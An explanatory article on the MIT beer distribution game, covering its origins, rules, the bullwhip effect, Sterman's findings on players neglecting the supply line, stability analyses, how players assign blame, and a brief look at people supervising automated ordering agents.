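# The beer distribution game and the supervision of interacting automated agents

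## What is the beer distribution game?

The beer distribution game, or beer game, is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each simulated week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next business up the chain (the factory decides how many to brew), and the team tries to serve its customers at the lowest total cost. Players move chips and slips of paper along a printed board or play on a screen. MIT Sloan, the business school that developed the game, offers an online version for groups of four to four hundred or more.

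The game grew out of a real problem at General Electric. In 1956 and 1957, people there were puzzled that their household-appliance factory in Kentucky would work three shifts, seven days a week, in one year and lay off half its people two or three years later. They blamed business cycles. Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who knew control theory, was not quite persuaded. He simulated the factory by hand in a notebook, with one line per week and columns for employees, production, inventory and unfilled orders. Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, quotes his recollection that the swings appeared on paper even when market demand was constant. These calculations were the start of system dynamics, the study of how delays and feedback inside a system shape its behaviour over time.

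Forrester's group turned the model into an exercise for MIT's summer sessions, with three businesses in 1958 and four in 1960. Most accounts date the game to the 1960s, which is about right for the board version, though the idea is a few years older. Costs were added in 1969, and beer became the product in 1973. In 1984 John Sterman, also at MIT, wrote down a standard protocol and gave the game its present name.

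### The rules

Each of the four businesses is a *stage* of the chain (some papers write "echelon"). Beer moves *downstream*, towards the customer, and orders move *upstream*, towards the factory.

A stage's *stock* is the beer it has on hand. Each case in stock at the end of the week costs $0.50. If a stage can't fill all its orders, the cases it still owes are its *backlog*, and each one costs $1.00 a week until it ships. The team's score is the sum of these costs over all four stages and all weeks. Each player puts a dollar into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total wins it. Since a missing case costs twice as much as a spare one, it makes sense to keep a little extra stock, but players pay for that stock every week.

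Everything takes time. An order slip spends two weeks on its way to the supplier and the beer spends two weeks on its way back, so a retailer, wholesaler or distributor waits at least four weeks for an order, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its own brewing and has no limit on how much it can brew. (Accounts differ slightly here. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind the best-known experiment with the game, gives a retailer's wait as three weeks in one passage and as never less than four in another. If one follows a slip box by box through the current instructions, it comes to four.)

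Players may not talk to one another about the game. Only the retailer sees customer demand, by turning over one card a week. The other players see only the order slips that arrive from the stage directly downstream. In practice, players still learn something about each other's positions. They sit side by side and can hear each other groan, and, as Sterman noted, anyone can look along the board and see how much beer the others are holding.

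The game is much simpler than a real supply chain. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) lists some of what it leaves out: machine breakdowns, strikes, transport problems, capacity limits, price changes, and rival buyers who compete for the same supply. A manager in a real company could blame any of these for an erratic order, but a player in the game cannot.

The game begins in balance. Every stage has 12 cases in stock, every shipping box and brewing box on the board holds 4 cases, every order slip reads 4, and customers buy 4 cases a week. For the first few weeks, the game leader has everyone order 4 so that they can learn the mechanics. In week 5, customer demand rises to 8 cases a week without warning, and it stays there for the rest of the game. This is the only outside change to the chain. The leader announces a game of 50 weeks but usually stops it at about 36, so that players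 can't run down their stock in preparation for the end.

### One week at the retailer

Take the retailer in week 5. She starts with 12 cases.

1. She takes in the 4 cases that have reached the end of the shipping lane, which gives her 16, and moves the shipment behind them one box closer.
2. She turns over the customer card. It reads 8, so she ships 8 cases and has 8 left.
3. She records her stock. Eight cases at $0.50 make $4.00 for the week.
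4. She moves last week's order slip one box closer to the wholesaler.
5. She writes a new order. This is her only real decision of the week.

Suppose she does the obvious thing and orders 8, because customers bought 8, and goes on copying customer demand onto her slip every week. The rules then fix what happens to her:

| Week | Cases arriving | Customers order | Stock | Backlog | On order | Cost |
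|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 16 | $6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 20 | $4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 24 | $2 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 28 | $0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 32 | $4 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 32 | $4 |

The first larger shipment arrives in week 9. By then, her deliveries have fallen short of her customers' orders by 4 cases a week for four weeks, or 16 cases in all. Her stock covered 12 of those, and the other 4 are a backlog, which she can clear only by ordering more than her customers do at least once.

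The "on order" column is her *supply line* (also called pipeline inventory), the goods she has ordered but not yet received. Sterman includes order slips still on their way to the supplier, her orders that the supplier has not been able to fill, and beer in transit. He illustrates the mistake of ignoring the supply line with a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry, without counting the meals already on their way from the kitchen.

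In the table, stock minus backlog plus supply line comes to 28 in every row. Without meaning to, the retailer has been following an *order-up-to rule*, which is to order just enough to bring that sum to a fixed target:

order = target − (stock − backlog + supply line), and never less than zero.

In week 5, just before she orders, she has 8 cases in stock and 12 on the way, for a total of 20, so she orders 8 to reach her target of 28. As long as the target doesn't change, the rule always has her order the same amount as the last order she received, because only that order has changed the total since she ordered the week before.

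*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) calls this rule a base-stock policy and notes that it is optimal at each stage under the game's conditions: no charge for placing an order, no capacity limits, and costs that rise in proportion to the number of cases. The player still has to find the right target, which is hard because it depends on how much customers buy. A target of 28 leaves 12 cases of spare stock when customers buy 4 a week, and falls 4 cases short when they buy 8.

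Suppose the retailer notices the shift at once and raises her target to 32. She orders 12 cases in week 5 and 8 a week after that. As long as the wholesaler can ship what she orders, her backlog is gone by week 9. But the wholesaler receives slips for 4, then 12, then 8 cases, and nothing on them marks the 12 as a one-time correction, even though customer demand never went above 8. If he takes the 12 for a trend, or wants to rebuild his own stock as well, he will order more than 12 cases from the distributor.

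This growth in the variability of orders from one stage to the next upstream is called the *bullwhip effect*. A common measure is the variance of the orders a stage places divided by the variance of the orders it receives, where a value above 1 means amplification. Sterman argues that some amplification is unavoidable after an unexpected rise in demand, because stock falls while the new orders are on their way, and a stage can rebuild it only by receiving more than it ships for a while. But the delays alone don't force players into repeated swings between shortage and glut.

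MIT News reported on a 2012 session with managers from a large multinational, in which one wholesaler's backlog grew from 1 case to 70 over ten weeks. Another team's wholesaler reached a backlog of 152 cases. A typical team ends up with costs of around $2,000, while the lowest possible cost is $200.

As a simple baseline, suppose four players only copy each incoming order onto their own slip. Working through the rules, the backlogs settle at 12 cases for the retailer, 8 for the wholesaler, 4 for the distributor and none for the factory, and the team pays $792 over 36 weeks, or $1,128 over the full 50. This is a poor result, and customers are still waiting for beer at the end of the game, but typical teams that think about their orders pay a good deal more. Sterman traced much of their trouble to players losing track of beer they had ordered but not yet received.

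### Two places for a person

The rules don't require human players. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Once software can run a stage, a person can have one of two places in the system.

One position for a person is inside the chain, as a *player* who runs one stage while automated agents run the others. Like the retailer in the table above, the player places one order a week, based mostly on what reaches that stage.

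The other place is above the chain, as a *supervisor*. A supervisor sets the agents' targets and limits, such as an order-up-to target or a cap on spending, and can pause or overrule them, but does not write the weekly slips. A supervisor may well see all four stages at once, and each change of target affects every later order. The delays remain, so if a supervisor raises the retailer's target today, the extra beer still takes four weeks to arrive.

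A classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares the two arrangements, though with a single inventory and no chain. In two of its three conditions, participants placed every order themselves, with a recommendation from either a standard inventory algorithm or a language model that built on the algorithm's output. In the third, the model placed the orders itself and participants could only give it guidance. Each participant played once under each condition. A person in the third condition can still be wrong about inventory, but the error can affect orders only through the guidance they give the model.

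There is much more evidence about how people behave inside the chain than about how they supervise it. Researchers have recorded the orders of human players for decades, but work on supervisors is recent and thin. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), for example, uses a modified beer game to study how much autonomy to give the agents in a supply chain, and it presents the simulation as a demonstration. Much of what one might claim about supervisors is therefore inferred from players, who had a different job. Someone who would over-order as a wholesaler might set a sensible target for an automated wholesaler, or might keep raising the target every week until the beer arrives.

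## Why do players order too much and then too little?

Much of what researchers know about over-ordering in the beer game goes back to an experiment that Sterman published in *Management Science* in 1989. He tested whether a simple rule could reproduce players' orders. The rule fit fairly well, and it indicated that most players paid too little attention to the beer already on its way to them.

### The games

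Over four years, Sterman collected the records of 48 games with 192 players. Players had kept the records by hand and made mistakes, so he checked each game against a computer model of the board. He dropped a game if the figures for any stage were off by more than a few cases for more than a few weeks. That left eleven games with 44 players, who were undergraduates, MBA students and PhD students at MIT Sloan, executives from various firms taking short courses on simulation, and senior executives of a large computer company.

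Sterman excluded 37 of the 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. He found that the games with the wildest swings and the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain these errors. The teams he kept were therefore a little better than typical, so the results probably understate how badly people play.

These are the averages for the eleven games:

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
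|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customers raised their orders by 4 cases a week, but the factory raised its orders by 28, from 4 to 32. Almost every game went wrong in the same sequence. Stock fell first at the retailer, then at the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory. Players ordered more as their stock fell, and backlogs peaked between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer they had ordered arrived, stock rose well above its starting level, peaking between weeks 25 and 30, and players cut their orders, often to zero for weeks.

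Stock took an average of 21 weeks to return to its starting level, which Sterman gives as the length of the cycle. A game that stops around week 36 covers little more than one cycle, so the records can't show whether the swings would have continued. The factory's stock swung less than the wholesaler's or the distributor's, even though its orders swung the most. Sterman attributes this to the factory's delay, which is constant and shorter than everyone else's.

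The teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Sterman found the benchmark by giving all four stages the same kind of ordering rule, having a computer play the game with many different settings of the rule, and keeping the lowest cost. The game's equations were too complicated for him to solve for the best possible play, so a better strategy might cost a little less.

The simulated players had no more information during the game than the real ones. But Sterman chose their settings by how well they did against the actual demand, so the benchmark includes some hindsight. The winning settings leave every stage with no stock and no backlog once customers buy 8 cases a week. No real player could have known in week 5 that demand would stay at 8. It may be fairer to compare the teams with one whose players only copy each incoming order. That team would pay $792 over 36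 weeks without knowing anything in advance, and Sterman's teams paid about two and a half times as much.

### A rule for ordering

A person hammering a nail can check whether the head sticks out, hit it if it does, and check again. This simple rule works because each blow has an immediate, visible effect. It fails in a restaurant because food takes time to arrive, so Sterman's diner, who follows the same rule, keeps ordering until the first plate comes. A sensible diner allows for the delay by remembering what he has already ordered.

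To measure how far players did this, Sterman wrote their decision as a formula:

order = max(0, expected demand + alpha × (target − stock − beta × supply line))

*Expected demand* is the player's guess at the next incoming order. Sterman assumed that players update this guess each week to theta times the latest order plus (1 − theta) times the old guess, where theta is between 0 and 1. If theta is 1, the player expects the next order to equal the latest one, and if it is 0, the guess never changes.

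If her stock is where she wants it, ordering the expected demand will keep it there. The rest of the formula corrects for stock that is too low or too high, with any backlog counted as negative stock. The *adjustment rate*, alpha, is the fraction of the shortfall that she adds to her order each week. With a shortfall of 10 cases and an alpha of 0.3, she adds 3 cases. Psychologists call this "anchoring and adjustment", because people start from a figure they have and then shift it for whatever else seems to matter. Sterman doesn't assume that players work out the formula in their heads, only that the pressures on them push their orders in these directions.

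The *supply-line weight*, beta, is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. At 1, she counts a case on its way as much as a case in the storeroom, while at 0 she ignores each order until it arrives. Her *target* is the stock she wants plus beta times the supply line she wants, so a player who counts more of the supply line needs a larger target to end up with the same stock. The zero at the front of the formula keeps orders from going negative, since players can't send beer back.

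When alpha and beta are both 1, the formula becomes the order-up-to rule, and the level is expected demand plus the target. These were also the best values in Sterman's benchmark search. The best theta was 0, which means the simulated players expected demand of 4 cases a week for the whole game. They still ordered more when demand exceeded 4, because their stock fell and they replaced what they lost. With a target of 28, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor ordered up to 32 cases, which happens to be just enough for a four-week wait at 8 cases a week.

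### What the players did

For each of the 44 players, Sterman searched for the values of theta, alpha, beta and the target that came closest to reproducing the orders on the record sheet. On average, the fitted rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders (a mean R² of 0.71). It accounted for less than half of the variation for only six players. That is a good fit for a formula with four adjustable numbers, especially given that some players told Sterman afterwards that their reasoning was much too subtle for it to capture.

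Sterman also ran a harder test, replaying whole games with each player's fitted rule in place of the player. An error at one stage then affects all the others, and the match was looser, with simulated costs accounting for 40% of the variation in actual costs. The simulated teams did about 5% better than the people they imitated. Sterman attributes this to people changing their orders from week to week for no apparent reason, which a formula doesn't do.

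The average alpha was 0.26 and the average beta was 0.34, so a typical player corrected about a quarter of a shortfall each week and took account of only about a third of the beer on its way. For four players, alpha came out at exactly 0, which makes beta meaningless. Of the other 40, nine had a beta of exactly 0, and only five had one above two thirds. The estimates for individual players are rough, and Sterman couldn't statistically distinguish 15 of the betas from zero. Theta is rougher still, because a retailer whose customers always order 8 gives a researcher almost no evidence of how she forms expectations.

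Another calculation weakly supports the same conclusion. By comparing targets across players with different betas, Sterman estimated that they wanted about 14 cases in stock and about 8 on order. The first number is close to the 12 cases that everyone starts with, and he suspects that players took the starting stock as normal. The second is too low, because with a four-week wait, even the old demand of 4 cases a week requires 16 cases on order. But differences in beta explained only 9% of the differences in targets, so these estimates are a poor guide to any particular player's targets.

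Players neglect the supply line partly because beer on its way costs them nothing and is easy to overlook, while they can see their stock and backlog and pay for both every week. But Sterman notes that people also ignored the supply line in many later experiments that displayed it prominently, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* reports the same underweighting even when customer demand was constant and everyone knew it.

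People may have a more basic difficulty understanding how things accumulate over time. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 225 graduate students at MIT Sloan a short exercise on paper. In it, a firm sells 10,000 units a week and wants to keep 50,000 in stock. Orders suddenly rise by 10%, and the firm needs four weeks to change its production. The students had to sketch how production would change.

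Stock falls during those four weeks, so production has to rise above the new level of orders for a while to refill it. Only 44% drew production rising above orders. Most had it climb to the new level of orders and stop there, which would leave the stock permanently low. When the exercise also asked for a sketch of the stock, only 23% got production right, compared with 63% when it didn't.

People tend to produce too little in the written exercise, whereas they order too much in the game. Sterman attributes both errors to a poor understanding of accumulation. That seems plausible, but the tasks differ too much for the exercise to show how the game's players were thinking.

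### Two factories

The effect of beta is easiest to see in two players who both ran a factory.

In the team called Grizzly, the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases around the middle of the game, which emptied the factory's stock and created a backlog. The player at the factory had an alpha of 0.65 and a beta of 0, so each week he ordered about two thirds of whatever he was short. He did this for three weeks before any of the extra beer was ready, so he ordered roughly twice what he needed. His orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19. Beer kept arriving after he cut his orders, and his stock climbed to 69 cases. By then, the distributor also had too much beer and was ordering only about 5 cases a week, so the factory finished the game with a large surplus.

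The factory in the team called Suds had a harder time, because its distributor's orders reached 50. But the factory's player had an alpha of 0.35 and a beta of 1.05, which amounts to counting the whole supply line. His orders peaked and began to fall while his backlog was still growing, because he could see that he had already ordered enough to clear it.

Sterman compared the rise in each factory's orders with the earlier rise in its distributor's orders. For Grizzly, the factory's rise was almost three times as large as the distributor's. For Suds, the factory's rise was 85% as large, so the factory damped the swing that reached it. We can't attribute the whole contrast to beta, because the two players faced different orders and differed in other ways, such as the Suds player correcting shortfalls more slowly.

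### One stage, week by week

In a made-up example, a single stage has 12 cases in stock and a supplier who never runs out. Orders arrive three weeks after they are placed, which is the factory's delay in the game. Demand has long been 4 cases a week, but in week 1 it rises to 8 and stays there. The player expects next week's demand to equal this week's (theta = 1) and corrects the whole shortfall at once (alpha = 1).

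We can compare two versions of this player. The *counting player* has a beta of 1 and a target of 20, made up of 12 cases in stock and 8 on order. The *forgetful player* has a beta of 0 and a target of 12. Before week 1, both order 4 cases a week and their stock stays at 12. In the table, "on order" means the supply line just before the player writes her new order, and a negative stock is a backlog.

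| Week | Counting: stock | Counting: on order | Counting: new order | Forgetful: stock | Forgetful: on order | Forgetful: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
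| 9 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 13 | 4 | 16 | 8 | −4 | 32 | 24 |

In week 1, the two players each receive 4 cases, ship 8, end up 4 short and order 8 + 4 = 12.

Their orders first differ in week 2, when both have 4 cases in stock. The counting player adds the 16 cases she has on order, which brings her to her target of 20, so she orders only the 8 she needs to cover demand. The forgetful player looks only at her stock, which is 8 cases below its target, and orders 16 cases, half to cover demand and half to make up the shortfall. But she already ordered 4 of those 8 missing cases last week. In week 3, she is 12 short and orders 20, and in week 4 she is 8 short and orders 16. Over these four weeks, she orders 32 cases more than her customers do, when 12 would have brought her stock back from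 zero to its target.

In week 5, her stock is exactly 12, and she orders 8. There are 36 cases on their way, but a colleague looking only at her storeroom would not see them and would say that she had everything under control. Within two weeks, her stock is at 32.

Then she makes the same mistake in the other direction. From week 6 to week 9, she has more than enough stock and orders nothing. That would be reasonable for a week or two, but she ignores her emptying supply line. By week 10, her stock is down to 16 with nothing on the way, and she orders only 4. Three weeks later, she has a backlog and places her largest order yet.

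At the game's prices, the counting player pays $26 over the 13 weeks and the forgetful player pays $86. The counting player's stock settles at 4 instead of 12 because higher demand keeps more beer in the supply line and she hasn't raised her target. She could fix this with one larger order.

The supplier's view is different again. The counting player sends him slips for 12, 8, 8 and 8. The forgetful player sends 12, 16, 20, 16 and 8, then four weeks of zeros, and then 4, 12, 20 and 24. Nothing on these slips would tell him that her customers have bought exactly 8 cases every week. It looks like a boom and a collapse, followed by a bigger boom. (After the real games, most players did in fact blame the customers.)

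If the supplier is forgetful too, starts from the same position and has the same three-week delay, his first three orders after her first large slip are 20, 36 and 56. A rise in demand from 4 to 8 has thus led to an order for 56 two links up the chain. If both of them count the supply line, he orders 20, then 4, then 8 from there on. Counting therefore limits the amplification to two weeks but doesn't remove it, because the supplier still expects more orders like her single order for 12 and has to correct himself a week later.

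### Why the swings don't die out

Continuing the table shows that the forgetful player's swings don't shrink with time. From week 10 onwards, she orders 4, 12, 20, 24, 20, 8 and then five zeros, and this sequence repeats every 11 weeks for as long as demand stays at 8. Her average order over a cycle is exactly 8.

To see why, take the gap between her stock and her target of 12. Her stock changes each week by whatever arrives minus the 8 cases she ships. What arrives is the order she wrote three weeks ago, and that order was 8 minus the gap at the time. So, as long as the formula doesn't call for a negative order,

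gap this week = gap last week − gap three weeks ago.

Starting in week 1, the equation gives −4, −8, −12, −8, 0, 12, 20, 20, which matches the table. Each week she corrects the shortage from three weeks earlier, whatever has happened since. If only this equation applied, each full swing would be about three and a half times as large as the one before.

The swings stay within bounds because she can't place a negative order, so her stock never falls faster than her customers buy. Spiegler and Naim (2017), in *Investigating sustained oscillations in nonlinear production and inventory control models*, traced lasting cycles in a similar model to this same limit, even though demand didn't cycle. Mosekilde and Laugesen, in *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, analysed the complex behaviour of the whole game, where the nonlinearity also comes from quantities that can't fall below zero.

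The counting player avoids all this because she includes each order in her sums as soon as she writes it. A week later, the beer in the supply line already covers the shortfall, so she has no reason to order it again. She still has to wait for delivery, but the delay no longer distorts her orders.

Forgetting the supply line doesn't always cause lasting swings. If a player corrects a fraction alpha of the gap each week, each week's orders subtract that fraction of the gap from three weeks ago, and the swings fade if alpha is small enough. *Stability analysis of constrained inventory systems with transportation delay* (Wang, Disney and Wang, 2012) works out the limits for short delays. For a three-week wait and a beta of 0, alpha has to stay below about 0.62. The Grizzly factory's alpha was 0.65, just above that limit.

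*Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"* (Warburton, Disney and colleagues, 2004) gives a more general result for a continuous-time version of the rule. If beta is above one half, the swings die out however long the delay is. If beta is 0, they die out only when alpha times the delay is less than about 1.57, so a player who ignores the orders she has already placed must correct her stock more slowly the longer deliveries take. Only a quarter of Sterman's players had a beta above one half. These results are also useful outside the classroom, because firms deliberately use rules of this form. The paper mentions a company that uses one to control the flow of more than 6,000 products.

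By the same arithmetic, a player with the average alpha of 0.26 and beta of 0.34 would eventually settle down if her supplier never ran out. So she isn't like the forgetful player in the table, and forgetting alone can't explain what happened to the teams. In a real game, each stage passes a larger swing to the next, and suppliers do run out, which lengthens the delay just when players are ordering most. A longer delay can be enough to make a stage unstable. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a stage with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0 is stable until its delay grows by one period, and then it swings without end.

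A simulated chain of four average players behaves much like a human team. Sterman ran such a simulation with a little random noise, printed the result among four real games, and challenged readers to identify the simulated one.

A stage can also count its supply line but get the amount wrong. Some planning software estimates what is on order from past orders and an assumed delivery time instead of tracking each delivery. Wang and colleagues found that if the assumed time is two periods and the true one is one, or the other way round, even a stage with alpha and beta both at 1 never settles. They describe a company that paid bonuses for cutting suppliers' delivery times and measured the cuts in the same software that scheduled its production. Employees secretly changed the delivery times in the system without speeding up any deliveries. Production and stock swung wildly, and Wang and colleagues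 believe the false numbers were part of the reason.

The best alpha and beta for one player depend on how the other players behave. Sterman arrived at a value of 1 for both by giving the same values to all four stages. In *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, Edali and Yasarcan simulated 520 weeks in which one stage used an alpha and beta of 1 and the other three behaved like Sterman's average players. When that stage was the wholesaler, the team paid $34,684.50. The team paid $7,320 when the wholesaler instead used an alpha of 0.09 and a beta of 0.07, the best values Edali and Yasarcan found for it with these teammates.

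For the retailer, it made hardly any difference ($4,715 against $4,549), probably because the retailer's customers are steady. A wholesaler who corrects every gap in full reacts to each change in the retailer's orders and passes a bigger one upstream. The size of the effect may depend on the set-up, since every stage in these simulations aimed for a stock of zero and had no spare stock to absorb a mistake. At the factory, the best values were 0.95 and 0.78, not far from 1 and 1, but the team's costs fell from $32,937.50 to $7,605.50.

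## Whom do players blame, and does experience correct them?

When a game ends, the leader holds a debriefing. Sterman reports that most players are frustrated at being unable to control the chain and that many say they felt helpless. The leader then asks them to sketch what customer demand looked like during the game. Only the retailers have seen it, so everyone else has to guess.

Most players sketch demand as a wave that climbs from 4 cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then drops to between 0 and 12. Factory and distributor players tend to draw the largest waves, and wholesalers draw smaller ones. Only a few players suggest that demand was roughly constant.

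Players usually explain the sketch by saying that customers wanted more beer, so they ordered more, and then customers stopped buying just as the beer began to arrive. Few players suggest that their own orders caused the trouble, and even fewer mention the delays. When the leader reveals the real customer orders, many players are shocked, and some say they don't believe it.

This is fairly weak evidence about blame. It comes from classroom discussions with no control group, and Sterman writes of "most" and "few" players without giving counts. The sketches also resemble the orders the players received, which came in larger waves at each stage upstream. A factory player who has seen orders shoot up and then collapse might blame no one and still draw a large wave, because she wrongly assumes that the chain passed customer demand along unchanged.

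We could check this by showing the same order slips to people who hadn't played and asking them to sketch customer demand. If they drew the same waves, the sketches would show only that people can't work out customer demand from a distributor's orders.

### Why players ask for better forecasts

Sterman calls the players' story an *open-loop explanation*, one that attributes the swings to outside events and leaves out the player's own earlier actions. In a 1961 passage that Sterman quotes, Forrester similarly wrote that ordinary manufacturing and distribution practices can generate disturbances that people often blame on conditions outside the company.

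Many players blame customers for the swings and so ask for better forecasts. Sterman agrees that better forecasts would probably help, but he argues that even a perfect forecast won't stop a player from over-ordering if she ignores her supply line.

The forgetful player from the previous section shows why. She forecast customer demand correctly from week 1 onwards, but her inventory still swung between excess stock and backlog.

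She found out about the rise only when it happened. With three weeks' notice, she could have ordered the extra beer in time and avoided the shortfall, but any other small disturbance could still have started the swings. Suppose demand has been 8 cases a week for months, she knows it will stay at 8, and her stock is at its target of 12. In week 1, she drops a case and breaks it. She orders 9 cases that week to replace it, and 9 again in each of the next two weeks because the replacement hasn't arrived. By week 15, she has 19 cases in stock and orders only 1. In week 20, she has a backlog of 2 cases and orders 22.

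She is an extreme case, but a better forecast couldn't have helped her, because she already knew exactly what customers would buy.

This is also why Sterman expects players to learn slowly. Someone who thinks the customers were erratic has little reason to review her own orders. She can play again, get the same result and blame the customers again.

### Customers and teammates

In Sterman's game, players who blame erratic customers are wrong, but those who blame their teammates are partly right, because a distributor does receive wild orders from the wholesaler. However, a player can also cause the behaviour he complains about. A huge order may empty his supplier's stock and make his next deliveries late. If he runs out himself, he gives the player downstream a reason to order more.

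Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, collected written comments from players after the game. Their 192 participants were mostly business undergraduates. The players knew that customers bought a random number of cases, from 0 to 8, each week. Most still blamed their poor results on the erratic orders they had received, including customers' orders. Few noticed that they had also neglected their own supply line, even though the screen displayed it.

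In one condition, 10 of 32 players wrote that they had tried to keep their orders steady. Wu and Katok think that most players started with a sensible plan, trusted the others to do the same, and panicked when a big order came in or a delivery failed to arrive. This account is more sympathetic to players than Sterman's, but it relies on what they said after the game about their intentions. We can't tell from the comments how many players blamed customers and how many blamed teammates.

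Stricter measurements of blame are hard to find. The closest may be *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), which used records of people's reasons for their decisions in a simulated task. Participants were aware of the features that made the task complex but couldn't cope with them under either display format tested. This complicates the open-loop account, because a player may know that delays matter and still be unable to work out what to order.

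### One player and full information

If teammates were the main problem, people should do much better alone. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) tested 49 people one at a time, including MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents and CEOs.

Each player managed the industry that makes an economy's machinery and plant. Every two simulated years, the player decided how much new capacity to order for that industry. The screen showed every quantity in the economy, and players could take as long as they liked. They knew everything except how much the consumer-goods industry would order in future. Those orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units per period, and then stayed constant.

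The score was the average gap between the output the industry needed to produce and its capacity, so a lower score was better. The best possible score was 19. Players averaged 591, or 432 without one trial with an extremely high score, and the best player scored 78. Only four players had brought the economy back into balance by the end of the 36 periods.

In this economy, a player's orders add to demand because the industry has to build its own machines. An order for new capacity joins the queue of orders that the industry already can't fill, so the shortage gets worse before it gets better. Once the capacity arrives, the player stops ordering, and that part of demand disappears. In one typical trial, capacity rose from 500 units to more than 1,600, and the player then ordered nothing for years. According to Sterman, players were confused that ordering more seemed to widen the gap, and shocked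 when demand collapsed just as they caught up.

He then fitted their decisions to an ordering rule much like the one for the beer game. For 27 of the 49 players, he found no reliable sign that they took the supply line into account. With the players' average settings, the rule produced large cycles in the simulated economy. When he cut the link from the player's orders to demand, which also kept delivery times constant, the simulated economy settled quickly under the same rule, without cycles.

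So the players' ordering would have worked well if their decisions had not affected demand. This is better evidence for open-loop thinking than the sketches, because it comes from what people did. It isn't conclusive, since a player who knew about this effect but couldn't calculate it might order the same way.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the strength of such a link in a production game where sales depended partly on chance and partly on the player's own production. Thirteen students started the experiment and nine finished, each playing the game 13 times. Diehl told players how strong the link was and how long it took to act, but they still did worse when it was stronger. He scored each game as the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so that 1 was perfect. The average score was 0.70 with no link, about 0.61 with a weak one and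 about 0.48 with a strong one.

Diehl found no effect from the length of the delay, but nine people may be too few to reveal one. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) returned to these questions, and *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues) lists that experiment among those in which both longer delays and stronger feedback made performance worse.

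### What practice teaches

Diehl's players did improve over their 13 games. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) looked more closely at what people learn from repetition. They had 122 students in a system dynamics course run a company launching a new product, setting its price and target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Sales grew by word of mouth, then fell once most interested customers had bought the product. Each student was meant to play five times, in markets that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often customers replaced the product.

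In a typical first game, one student's capacity peaked just as orders reached their lowest point. With losses at $475 million, he wrote "fire the CEO" in his log. As the CEO in the game, he was blaming himself rather than the customers, but that wasn't enough for him to work out how to avoid the same result next time.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that projected recent sales growth forward and added a fixed margin to costs. On average, students earned 13% of the rule's profit in their first game and 63% in their fifth, though their improvement had slowed by then. The students did worst in the markets with strong feedback, and practice did not narrow that gap.

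The students seem to have learned roughly how big the market was. The capacity they aimed for at the start of a game rose from about 300,000 units in the first game to nearly 900,000 in the fifth. They also came to rely less on current sales, and they hardly learned to respond to sales growth. Knowing the market's size helps if the next market resembles the last one, but wouldn't help much with a different product.

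In the beer game, Wu and Katok tested the effects of practice and discussion separately. Some players first practised their own role for 20 weeks, others practised by running all four stages alone, and a third group had no practice. Everyone then had ten minutes to think about strategy, either alone or with their team, before a 48-week game. The table gives the median standard deviation of players' weekly orders, in cases. Customer demand had a standard deviation of 2.74 cases.

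| | Thinking alone | Talking with the team |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| Practice in one role | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| Practice running the whole chain | 2.77 | 1.75 |

Neither practice alone nor discussion alone made a statistically significant difference. Players who had run the whole chain and then talked with their team ordered much more steadily than those who had done neither. Three of the seven teams that had done both came close to an excellent plan, in which the retailer orders the same amount every week and absorbs the ups and downs in demand. Orders still tended to vary more upstream, partly because the plan has the other stages begin by running down their spare stock.

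With about eight teams in each condition, Wu and Katok could easily have missed a modest benefit from practice alone. Twenty weeks is also slightly less than one full cycle in Sterman's games, so a player may stop practising before she sees the full consequences of over-ordering. Wu and Katok describe an experiment in which Croson and colleagues had people play twice in the same role, with new teammates the second time. Orders were steadier in the second game, but the bullwhip effect persisted.

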